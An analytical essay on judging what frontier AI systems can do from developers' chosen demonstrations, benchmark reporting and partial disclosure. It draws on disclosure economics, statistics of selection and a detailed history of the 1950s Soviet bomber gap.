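# Estimating what frontier AI systems can do from chosen demonstrations and partial disclosure

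## What outsiders can and cannot see of a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and each decides how much to reveal about them. A company may sell access to anyone, give access to a few partners, publish test scores, or show only one impressive result. Forecasters, independent evaluators and governments (estimators, for short) still have to judge what the systems can do, because safety rules and budgets depend on the answer. Most of their evidence comes from the companies, which have a stake in what the estimators conclude. A company can mislead them without lying, through selective disclosure, which is the choice of which true results to publish and which to withhold.

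In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had stood for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. An internal model, meaning one that its developer uses but has not released, produced the proof. The proof is correct, and anyone can confirm this because it came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But a forecaster at the time could not have told from the proof whether the model could solve other problems of the same rank, solve this one again if run afresh, or manage a software project for a week.

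### Four questions behind one success

A demonstration is a success that a system's owner shows to outsiders. It bears on four separate questions: whether the system has ever done the task, how often it succeeds, how much computing and human help the success required, and whether the ability carries over to other tasks. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all four.

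The easiest question to settle is usually whether a system has ever done something, and outsiders can sometimes settle it without using the model. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained where the "seed" numbers behind a widely used digital-signature standard had come from. The US National Security Agency had supplied them decades earlier with no justification. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) described checking the answer with his own program, which reproduced the published seeds by feeding 1990s timestamps into an ordinary random number generator. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use the term "lower bound" for what this kind of success establishes, which is that the system can do at least this much.

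A single published success does not show how reliable a system is, meaning how often it succeeds at a kind of task. The system might succeed nine times in ten, or it might have succeeded once in a thousand tries. How much the success shows about reliability depends largely on the denominator, the number of attempts, problems or model versions from which the owner selected it. OpenAI did disclose some of this information. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it tried the model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. A month later OpenAI published a much larger batch of results from the same model, and *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports about 4,000 problems tried and 372 families of results.

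Those two releases also show how widely the computing used by a single model can vary. The Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), 10,000 AI agents, or copies of the model working in parallel. If every agent ran from start to finish, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of continuous work for one agent. Constantin reports that the results in the October batch needed on average about three hours of the computing that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro uses for extended thinking, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. A forecaster who knew only the September figure would have greatly overestimated the computing the model needs for everyday mathematics.

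Human help is harder for outsiders to see than computing. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, neither of which has any practical effect on systems in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* gives the cost as roughly $100,000 each and describes the researchers' part, on Anthropic's account, as project management, simple prompts and checking. Anthropic also shared the prompts, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of them. They show people repeatedly refusing to let the model settle for an easier target, with one complaining that models think the problem impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". The prompts are fairly described as simple, but that summary doesn't show how much of the persistence came from the humans.

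A model can also receive help before the first prompt. Valsorda credits the seed discovery to ten named people at Anthropic, one of whom, Steve Weis, had already published an investigation of the same mystery. Whether the Navier–Stokes proof had help of this kind is still disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the two had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison quotes Buckmaster's account that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions.

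The remaining question is whether test results carry over to real work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test, one can expect about the same on further questions from the same set. Real tasks are not drawn from that set, so the score may overestimate the model's ability because the test is easier than the job, or underestimate it because the test is too narrow to show what the model could do with fewer restrictions. Mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, and the model can discard failed attempts before anyone sees them. Most of what people want AI systems to do has no such checker, so even proving a very deep theorem is uncertain evidence that a model could run a clinical trial.

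Mathematicians have drawn up much the same list. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed the field and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to publish, with each result, the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For large batches, it also asks them to disclose how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) acknowledges drawing on this advice for the October release. If companies complied fully, outsiders would learn much about frequency, cost and help, but little about carry-over, which they can judge properly only by using the model on tasks of their own.

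### What each kind of evidence leaves hidden

A video or a single worked example is the least informative evidence an owner can offer, because it omits the failed attempts and whatever people did off camera. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that with an earlier OpenAI proof the public got "a flashy promotional video" while the company disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts or training data (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026).

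A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A developer's benchmark score is more informative than an example because it gives a rate, but it doesn't show which tests the developer left out or how it ran the others. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives some old but easy-to-follow cases. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on a broad multiple-choice test, using a prompt that let the model reason in steps. The rival models in the comparison had no such prompt, and under their conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The same announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for its own latest model about two months earlier. Chan advises trusting the specific figures, which are almost always right, but distrusting the headline above them.

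A score can mislead in two other ways. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be remembering the answers. A held-out benchmark, whose questions developers have not seen and could not train on, guards against this. The score may also belong to a different version of the model. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training, and a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions that differ a good deal. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus compared it with year-old figures for the first GPT-4. Chan found that Opus scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both.

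In a limited release, the owner gives a model to chosen partners or testers but not to the public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic planned to release Claude Mythos this way to organisations that defend software. The partners use the model for real work, but they may not be free to talk about it, and outsiders cannot see how it would perform for people the owner did not choose.

Outside tests, by a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, take the choice of questions away from the owner, but they don't reveal abilities that the testers fail to draw out. Evaluators call this drawing-out elicitation, and the prompts, tools and computing budget they use for it can change results greatly. On one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart report that after another team gave the same model better tools and procedures,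 it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and every time when it had several. No known method can show that testers have found everything a model can do, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on its abilities. Outside testers may also be unable to examine the system that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, so the public had to take the company's word.

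A public release gives outsiders the best evidence of what a model can do, because anyone can try it on any task. But outsiders still cannot see the capabilities that the developer's safeguards block, or any stronger models the developer has not released. According to Last Week in AI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Someone who asks Opus 5.5 to find a security flaw is therefore testing Opus 4.8, and will probably underestimate Opus 5.5.

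### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. Investors fund companies that seem to be ahead, customers buy the model that looks best, and good researchers like to join the winner. Exaggeration may also deter competitors, since a company that believes it is hopelessly behind may spend its money elsewhere. The mathematicians' panel asked companies not to treat theorems as marketing. But inflated claims are not always made in bad faith, and Chan acknowledges that many arise because it is hard to know how good a model is.

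Developers' reasons for keeping capabilities secret get less attention. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, observe that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little desire to sell the same help to competitors, and that a model known to be exceptional is a target for foreign thieves. Even the news that something is possible can shorten the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of ability and another matching it. The Navier–Stokes proof is an example, if OpenAI's account is right. The company says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and its agents had a proof by 5 September.

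Regulation gives developers another motive to understate what a model can do, because admitting a dangerous ability can bring new duties or delay a launch. Chan describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, which split the job into five parts. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five parts and students did better on three, and Chan reads the combined gains as statistically significant. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, which calls for a stricter threshold on each, and reported no significant effect. The stricter threshold is ordinary practice when the tests are separate, and Chan does not show that OpenAI meant to hide anything, but the choice of method made GPT-4 look less dangerous than another would have.

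A company can have reason to play up a model's ability in mathematics and, at the same time, play down its ability in biology. An estimator who marks down every company claim by a fixed amount will do well on the mathematics and badly on the biology. The correction has to depend on the ability in question, the audience and what the company stands to lose.

### What intelligence history can and cannot teach

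Intelligence agencies have long worked under these conditions. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union displayed some weapons, such as the bombers it flew over Moscow in 1955, and concealed others. American analysts had to estimate what existed from what they saw. Their conclusions went into National Intelligence Estimates, the US agencies' joint written judgements, which also noted dissents. Because the judgements were in writing and the facts often came out later, historians can see who was wrong, by how much and why. One recurring error is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another party reasons and chooses as the analyst would. AI forecasting has no comparable record yet.

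Soviet commanders could count their own bombers, but an AI developer does not fully know what its model can do, for the reason Barnett and Thiergart give about elicitation. Even an estimator who obtained every internal document would still have some uncertainty.

AI companies sell their products, so customers test many of the claims within months, whereas nobody in Washington could buy a Soviet bomber and fly it. When Google announced its language model PaLM, it claimed better results than any publicly available model on many language tasks, but, as Chan recounts, people who used such models came to prefer OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for most purposes. This testing is quick and cheap, and it exposes exaggeration about products on sale, but it can't check claims about models that are used only inside a company. Delaney and Acharya note that the models behind the main commercial products spend months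 in internal use first, and they expect that some important systems may never reach the public. The law may have to require companies to disclose information about those systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should report about internal models, partly to inform the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. Those reports would give regulators information that public forecasters don't have.

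## What a chosen success proves

Forecasters who never see those private reports must rely on the successes that companies choose to publish. A single success quickly becomes weaker evidence as the number of attempts behind it grows.

### One success out of many attempts

Let p be the chance that a system succeeds on any one attempt at a task. If its owner makes n independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of having at least one success to show is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

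Suppose an estimator is choosing between two hypotheses, a strong system with p = 0.5 and a weak one with p = 0.01. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The last column of the table assumes the estimator initially considered the two equally likely.

| Attempts (n) | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.5 | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.01 | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that the system is strong |
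|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | about 10 | 91% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | about 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 1 | 50% |

An outsider watching the demonstration sees exactly the same thing in every row.

The ratio of 50 holds only if the owner committed, before making the attempt, to showing the result. An owner that has already made an unknown number of attempts can meet this condition by agreeing to make one more, on a fresh task of the same kind, and to show the outcome whatever it is. A success on that attempt carries the full ratio of 50, regardless of the earlier attempts. A complete count of attempts is even more informative. If exactly 1 of 100 attempts succeeded, p is almost certainly far below 0.5.

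Companies seldom publish n, so the estimator usually has to weight several plausible values and average over them. The estimator should average the probabilities, not the ratios. If n is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the strong system has a success to show 83% of the time and the weak one 25%, a ratio of about 3.4. Averaging the three ratios would give about 21, which is far too high because a weak system mostly produces demonstrations when its owner has tried many times. If a weak system has produced a success, the chance that n was 100 is 86%. Even 3.4 may be too high, because the owner of a weak system has to keep trying for longer. An owner who has no deadline and stops only at the first success will always have something to show.

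The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts by one model at one problem rarely are. If one copy of the model lacks an idea that a proof needs, the others probably lack it too. Suppose the weak system's 1% success rate comes from solving 2% of problems half the time and the other 98% never. A hundred attempts at one problem, picked in advance, then produce a success about 2% of the time instead of 63%, and the ratio against a system that succeeds half the time on every problem stays near 50. But if the owner makes a hundred attempts at each of a hundred problems and shows one solution, the weak system has at least one solution to show 87% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.15. The number of different problems can therefore matter much more than the number of agents when judging selection. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but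 by its own account it chose that success from a short list of problems.

### The best of several scores

Developers can choose which scores to publish, as well as which successes. Suppose a developer trains n equally good versions of a model and tests each one, and every score is the true ability plus random error. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average exceed the true ability, and the excess grows with n. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two versions, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred.

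If every version of a model would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, the standard deviation of their scores on a 500-question test is about two percentage points. The best of ten versions will score about 73% and the best of a hundred about 75%, although none is better than the rest. For comparison, the prompt change in Chan's GPT-4o example moved the score by 1.5 points. A developer can select this way on a public leaderboard by entering private variants of a model and publishing only the best score.

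In practice the excess is often smaller than these figures. All the versions answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck. If they share half of the variance, the excess shrinks by about 30%. The versions may also differ in quality, so the winner may be somewhat better than the others, and if they do differ it probably is. Retesting the winner on new questions separates the two effects, because only real ability carries over.

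### What repeated failure shows

Evaluators often have the opposite kind of evidence, a run of failures. If the success rate is p, the chance of zero successes in n fair attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After zero successes in 100 attempts, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%, and after zero in 1,000, below about 0.3%. Even a 0.3% rate may be too high when a system has many users, because it would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

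An upper bound on what a model can do holds only for the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. Two teams tested GPT-4 Turbo on software exploits, and the second team had better tools. An upper bound based on the first team's results would have been correct for that team's set-up but far too low for the second team's.

A developer that wants its model to seem harmless can also select among failures. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task 15% of the time, and the developer tests it in twenty batches of twenty attempts. The developer should expect about 60 successes in total, but there is about a 55% chance that at least one batch contains none. If it published only that batch, the result would be true, but a reader applying the formula would put the success rate below 14%. Readers therefore need to know the total number of attempts to interpret published failures,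 just as they do for published successes.

### Silence as evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under some conditions, nobody should believe a company that says nothing about its results, and that companies would therefore hide nothing. In the model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

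This argument is known as unravelling, and Kevin Smith gives an example in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Students' GPAs are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least a 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers infer that the remaining students have an average GPA of 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 now gains by revealing their GPA, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, so the students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the student with the lowest GPA has nothing to gain by revealing it.

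AI companies do not disclose everything. One good explanation is that the audience may not know whether a company has a result to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, as Smith describes it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

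The same thing can happen with test scores. Suppose developers' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but a quarter of developers have no score and the audience can't tell which ones. Developers who score below 33 will then stay silent. They make up another quarter of the total and average about 17, while the developers with no score would average 50 if tested. Because the two groups are equal in size, the audience estimates a silent developer's score at 33, so a developer who scored exactly 33 does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks a score, those who score below 9 can still hide their results. This fits AI fairly well, since outsiders seldom know which tests a company has run.

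Developers may also stay silent because disclosure would help competitors or require expensive checking. Suppose scores are spread evenly as before, and these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing c points of reputation. Smith's equation then gives a disclosure threshold of 2c. If c is 10, everyone scoring below 20 stays silent, and if c is 30, so does everyone below 60, including some developers with above-average results. If c is 50 or more, nobody discloses. An estimator should therefore read silence less harshly when disclosure has large drawbacks.

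Those models treat the cost as the same for everyone. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone else into an action that harms the discloser, and better news makes that action more likely. In some of its equilibria, firms disclose only middling results. A very capable AI model can attract regulators and thieves, so the strongest developers may stay silent as well as the weakest. Competition can favor either disclosure or silence. According to Smith, firms tend to publish news that would discourage rivals and hold back news that would encourage them. A breakthrough can do both, since it shows that the company is ahead and that the achievement is possible.

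Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory experiments in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

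Such feedback is scarce for internal models. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, an audience that takes silence to mean "about average" will assume a silent developer scores 50. Every developer below 50 then stays silent, and their true average is 25.

The theory can also predict too much concealment. Smith points out that managers often publish bad news, more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. A company that publishes an unflattering result is therefore not necessarily hiding a worse one.

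### When selected data tell more than random data

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a selected result is in many cases worth at least as much as a random one, provided the audience knows how much selection took place. They compare an evaluator who sees one random measurement with another who sees the highest of k measurements and knows k. Each measurement is the true quality plus noise. Selection raises the figure, but an evaluator who knows k can allow for that. Which evaluator learns more depends on whether the highest of k measurements varies more or less than a single one.

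With normal noise, the standard deviation of the best of ten draws is only 59% as large as that of a single draw, because very lucky draws are so rare that the luckiest of ten is lucky by a fairly predictable amount. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best of ten may be an extreme outlier, and its standard deviation is 24% larger than that of a single draw. The Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, lies between these two cases. With Gumbel noise, choosing the best of k draws adds a constant, log k, and changes nothing else. In general, the effect of selection on a single reported measurement depends on F, the noise's cumulative distribution function. More selection always makes the measurement more informative if −log F is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of −log F curves downward, and always less informative if that logarithm curves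 upward.

An average over many test questions has roughly normal error. So if a developer said that a score was the best of ten equally good versions, that score would be better evidence of their shared ability than the score of one version picked at random. Developers rarely say how many versions they chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected result can still be better evidence than a random one. They also find that selection can help evaluators who are completely unaware of it, if they start out strongly inclined to reject the claim. These evaluators accept too few products, and inflated evidence makes them wrongly reject fewer good ones, which can outweigh the harm from the bad ones they let through.

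The owner does not always gain from selection. If the measurement noise follows a Gumbel distribution, an audience that expects selection corrects for it completely, and the owner has wasted whatever it spent on the extra measurements. A company in this position would serve its own interests better by committing in advance either to make no extra measurements or to disclose how many it made.

These results apply to graded measurements. In the table above, which covers plain success or failure, selection made the evidence much weaker, but those hypotheses were fairly easy to tell apart with one attempt. Suppose the question is whether a system solves a very hard kind of problem once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000. A single attempt will almost certainly fail either way, so the estimator learns almost nothing from it. With 100 attempts, the better system has at least one success to show 63%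 of the time, and the worse one only 1% of the time. Anyone who wants to know whether a rare ability exists should want the owner to make many attempts and report the number.

### Showing a secret capability

States face a similar choice to the company's, except that showing a weapon can destroy its usefulness. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study "clandestine capabilities", which work only while the adversary is unaware of some weakness. A software exploit, for example, may become worthless as soon as the enemy fixes the flaw, while a new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime rivalry a state can gain by revealing some clandestine capabilities, because doing so may deter the rival or change what it decides to build. Many scholars had previously assumed that states would almost always keep them secret.

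In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that whether a state reveals or conceals a capability depends on how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary can counter it. A state can safely show a capability that it could replace and that the adversary would take years to counter, but it will hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. In mixed cases, the choice depends on how long the adversary would need to respond.

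Their main case is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. American officials guarded it closely in the 1960s because it could warn them of a major war in a way few other sources could, and because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. The Soviets learned of it anyway from a spy ring around John Walker of the US Navy, and moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability and was more confident that the Soviets could not build truly quiet submarines. Its admirals then discussed it far more openly, including in testimony to Congress.

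A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The United States apparently let the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had produced a system to counter stealth aircraft. OpenAI's release of a proof without the model that found it is similar in that rivals learn what is possible but not how to do it, though it involved no false details.

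Appearances can make a force seem stronger or weaker than it is. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck and looked formidable, while American ships kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull and looked unimpressive. A state may also display a capability to make a rival waste money. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal just enough to provoke competitors into paying for defences against a capability they only partly understand.

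The theory implies that owners disproportionately show the capabilities they lose little by exposing. In AI this probably favours mathematics, because a theorem keeps most of its value once published, while an attack on a particular program stops working once someone repairs the program. If a company publishes many theorems and few attacks, outsiders therefore learn rather little about which it is better at. The parallel with weapons is incomplete, because a model that can find one flaw can usually look for others even after the first is published.

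### Results that are hard to produce and easy to check

Some outputs prove that someone produced them, however many attempts failed first. Examples include a computer-checked mathematical proof and the recovered inputs behind a published cryptographic seed.

The output must be too hard to produce by luck. If a blind guess passes the check with probability g, the probability that at least one of n guesses passes is at most n times g. For a multiple-choice question with four options, g is one in four, so an owner who can try twice has a 44% chance of getting a correct answer to show from a system that only guesses. For a long proof, g is so small that no feasible number of random attempts is likely to produce a valid one. The check must also be sound. When people judge an output by how convincing it looks, as with a business plan or a medical recommendation, more attempts give the owner more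 chances to find one whose faults nobody notices.

Even a perfect check of a success doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Without a known limit on the number of attempts, a single verified success is compatible with any success rate above zero. If outsiders could establish that the owner made no more than 1,000 independent attempts, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the system succeeds more than about once in 20,000 tries, since a lower rate would have given the owner less than a 5% chance of even one success.

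## The bomber gap: Soviet aircraft over Moscow, 1955

The bomber gap was a mistaken belief, common in Washington in the second half of the 1950s, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. It began with aircraft the Soviets chose to fly over Moscow in front of foreign observers.

Most of the argument concerned the M-4, a four-engine jet that Western intelligence called the Bison and compared with the American B-52. Earlier Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. The Soviets first showed a Bison at the May Day parade of 1954. That year, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history, the intelligence agencies projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 in National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-5-54.

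### How ten aircraft became forty

At the Aviation Day display of July 1955, what appear to have been the same ten Bison bombers flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers took them for at least 20. Because some of any bomber fleet is under repair on a given day, analysts estimated that the total could be as high as 40 at normal serviceability rates. According to the CIA history, the ten were probably all the Bisons the Soviets had built.

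If so, the count was four times too high. The trick doubled it, and a correction doubled it again. That correction is sensible for a routine day's flying, but it failed here because the Soviets had picked the day and apparently made a special effort to get everything into the air.

The story that the same bombers flew past repeatedly is a later reconstruction. The CIA history says only that people "subsequently attributed" the crisis to a Soviet deception, and other versions differ on the details. In a popular version, ten Bisons passed the stand and returned with eight more, so that 28 aircraft appeared to pass. Michael Krepon's *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) says that ten bombers, including both Bisons and Bears (Tu-95 turboprop heavy bombers), passed six times and were counted as 60. The declassified estimates of the time support neither 28 nor 60.

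American analysts considered whether they had fallen for a hoax. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*, a special estimate of May 1957, the agencies judged that deception had probably not inflated their count of existing bombers, since the Soviets had passed up easy ways to raise it. The estimate's main discussion of bombers doesn't mention a circling formation, but it records that competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. So if the Soviets did simulate 20 Bisons in July 1955, they actually had that many within about nine months.

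### How a count became a forecast

American forecasts were already rising before Aviation Day. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), an outline prepared for the National Security Council on 27 April, gives the Air Force's calculation. Observers at rehearsals for the May Day parade had seen as many as ten Bisons in formation at once, so they could not have counted the same aircraft twice as it circled. From those ten the Air Force inferred that at least 17 existed, and from the 17 that production had begun in August 1954. It then assumed that output would grow as the factories worked up to full production. The Soviets would then have built 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when the factories would be making 13 a month. The previous estimate had been 50 in service by mid-1957.

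Seventeen aircraft in nine months is about two a month. If the Air Force had extended that rate, it would have forecast fewer than 80 Bisons by the end of 1957. Almost all of the remaining 170 or so came from assumed growth in output, and the aircraft over Moscow provided no information about that growth.

In *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (2018), the museum curator James E. David traces the whole controversy to these April figures. By 22 May, according to Papers Past's *New Russian Planes*, the magazine *Aviation Week* was telling Americans that they should be shocked by the growth of Soviet air power and accusing senior civilian officials of hiding what had flown. The July display may well have made the controversy worse, but it came too late to have started it.

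The agencies' joint forecast rose much further the following March. In NIE 11-56, published as the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), they estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in operational units in January 1956. They expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in units by mid-1959, and expected the Soviets to have built about 700 Bisons in total by then. Going from 40 Bisons to 700 in three and a half years would have required an average of nearly 16 new aircraft a month.

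| Estimate | Projection | Date projected |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100 jet heavy bombers | Mid-1959 |
| Air Force calculation (April 1955) | 247 Bisons built | End of 1957 |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in units | Mid-1959 |
| Special NIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in units | Mid-1960 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (1957) | 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers | 1960 |
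| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers | 1960 |

According to the CIA history, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service with their long-range air force. The 1954 projection, made when the Soviets had shown only one Bison, was more accurate than any the agencies produced in the next three years.

Popular accounts also say, correctly, that analysts expected 800 Soviet bombers by 1960. The figure comes from the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), the January 1957 estimate in the table, and combines 500 Bisons with 300 Bears. The agencies published it a year and a half after Aviation Day and did not reach it by scaling up 28 aircraft. They cited an increase in bomber regiments, the replacement of older aircraft and signs that the Soviets were developing in-flight refuelling.

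### What the analysts assumed about Soviet plans

In the foreword to NIE 11-56, the agencies warned that their forecast rested partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They judged that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so through 1959, and would therefore put substantial effort into building long-range bombers. The agencies also noted that the Soviets might prefer to concentrate on missiles, which is the development that proved the forecast wrong. They added that they could not "say with confidence" that the Soviets would have the forces described.

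The argument is reasonable, but it is also mirror-imaging, since it describes fairly well what the United States was doing. In the CIA history's account, analysts had also expected Soviet bombers to follow the American order, from a copy of the B-29, perhaps through an equivalent of the B-36, to something like the B-52. When a jet resembling the B-52 appeared early, they took it as a sign of a crash programme and still assumed that the Soviets wanted a large fleet. The Bear, which became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force, puzzled them for a similar reason. According to the April 1955 National Security Archive document, the intelligence community could not explain why the Soviets would build a second heavy bomber when a tanker seemed more urgent.

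These assumptions inflated the long-range forecast more than the displays did, and the agencies came close to admitting it. In their May 1957 study of deception, they wrote that even a mistaken count of current bombers would only slightly affect the figure for 1960, because that figure rested mostly on "deduction and argument". They thought it unlikely that the Soviets were keeping up a modest bomber programme just to mislead them. But they based this judgment on the same general principles, that the Soviets needed an intercontinental force and would have to rely on bombers for some years. The agencies saw this weakness and wrote that they could not rule out "self-deception". The displays still mattered because they persuaded analysts that mass production had started early, which gave the analysts a starting point for applying their assumptions.

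The number of aircraft in a display is also a poor guide to the size of a fleet, even when no aircraft flies past twice. Observers saw ten Bisons together in April 1955 and 22 a year later. On May Day 1957 they saw ten again, according to the CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957). The Air Force's multiplier overestimated the fleet in 1955, but applied to the 1957 display it would have given 17 Bisons, less than half of the 35 to 45 that the CIA then believed were in service.

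### The Air Force's stake in a high figure

The Air Force wanted more B-52s, and a large Soviet bomber fleet was its best argument for them. Krepon notes that advocates of air power had been calling for more bombers since at least 1948. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on the subject. General Curtis LeMay testified there that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 on.

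The record of dissents fits this explanation. In January 1957 the Army's intelligence chief objected to the forecast of 500 Bisons and proposed a range of 180 to 500. He pointed out that the forecast required more than ten new aircraft a month, while the evidence indicated two or three, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. In 1956 everyone had accepted a general warning that the Soviets might not end up with the forces described, but this had also moved from the main text of the foreword into a footnote. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff wanted it restored, but the Air Force's intelligence chief did not join them.

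The split continued in the next annual estimate. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison written for the White House, noted that the Army and Joint Staff thought the new figures were too high and the Navy favoured the lower end. The figures were supposed to include tankers, but the Air Force maintained that the figures would cover bombers alone.

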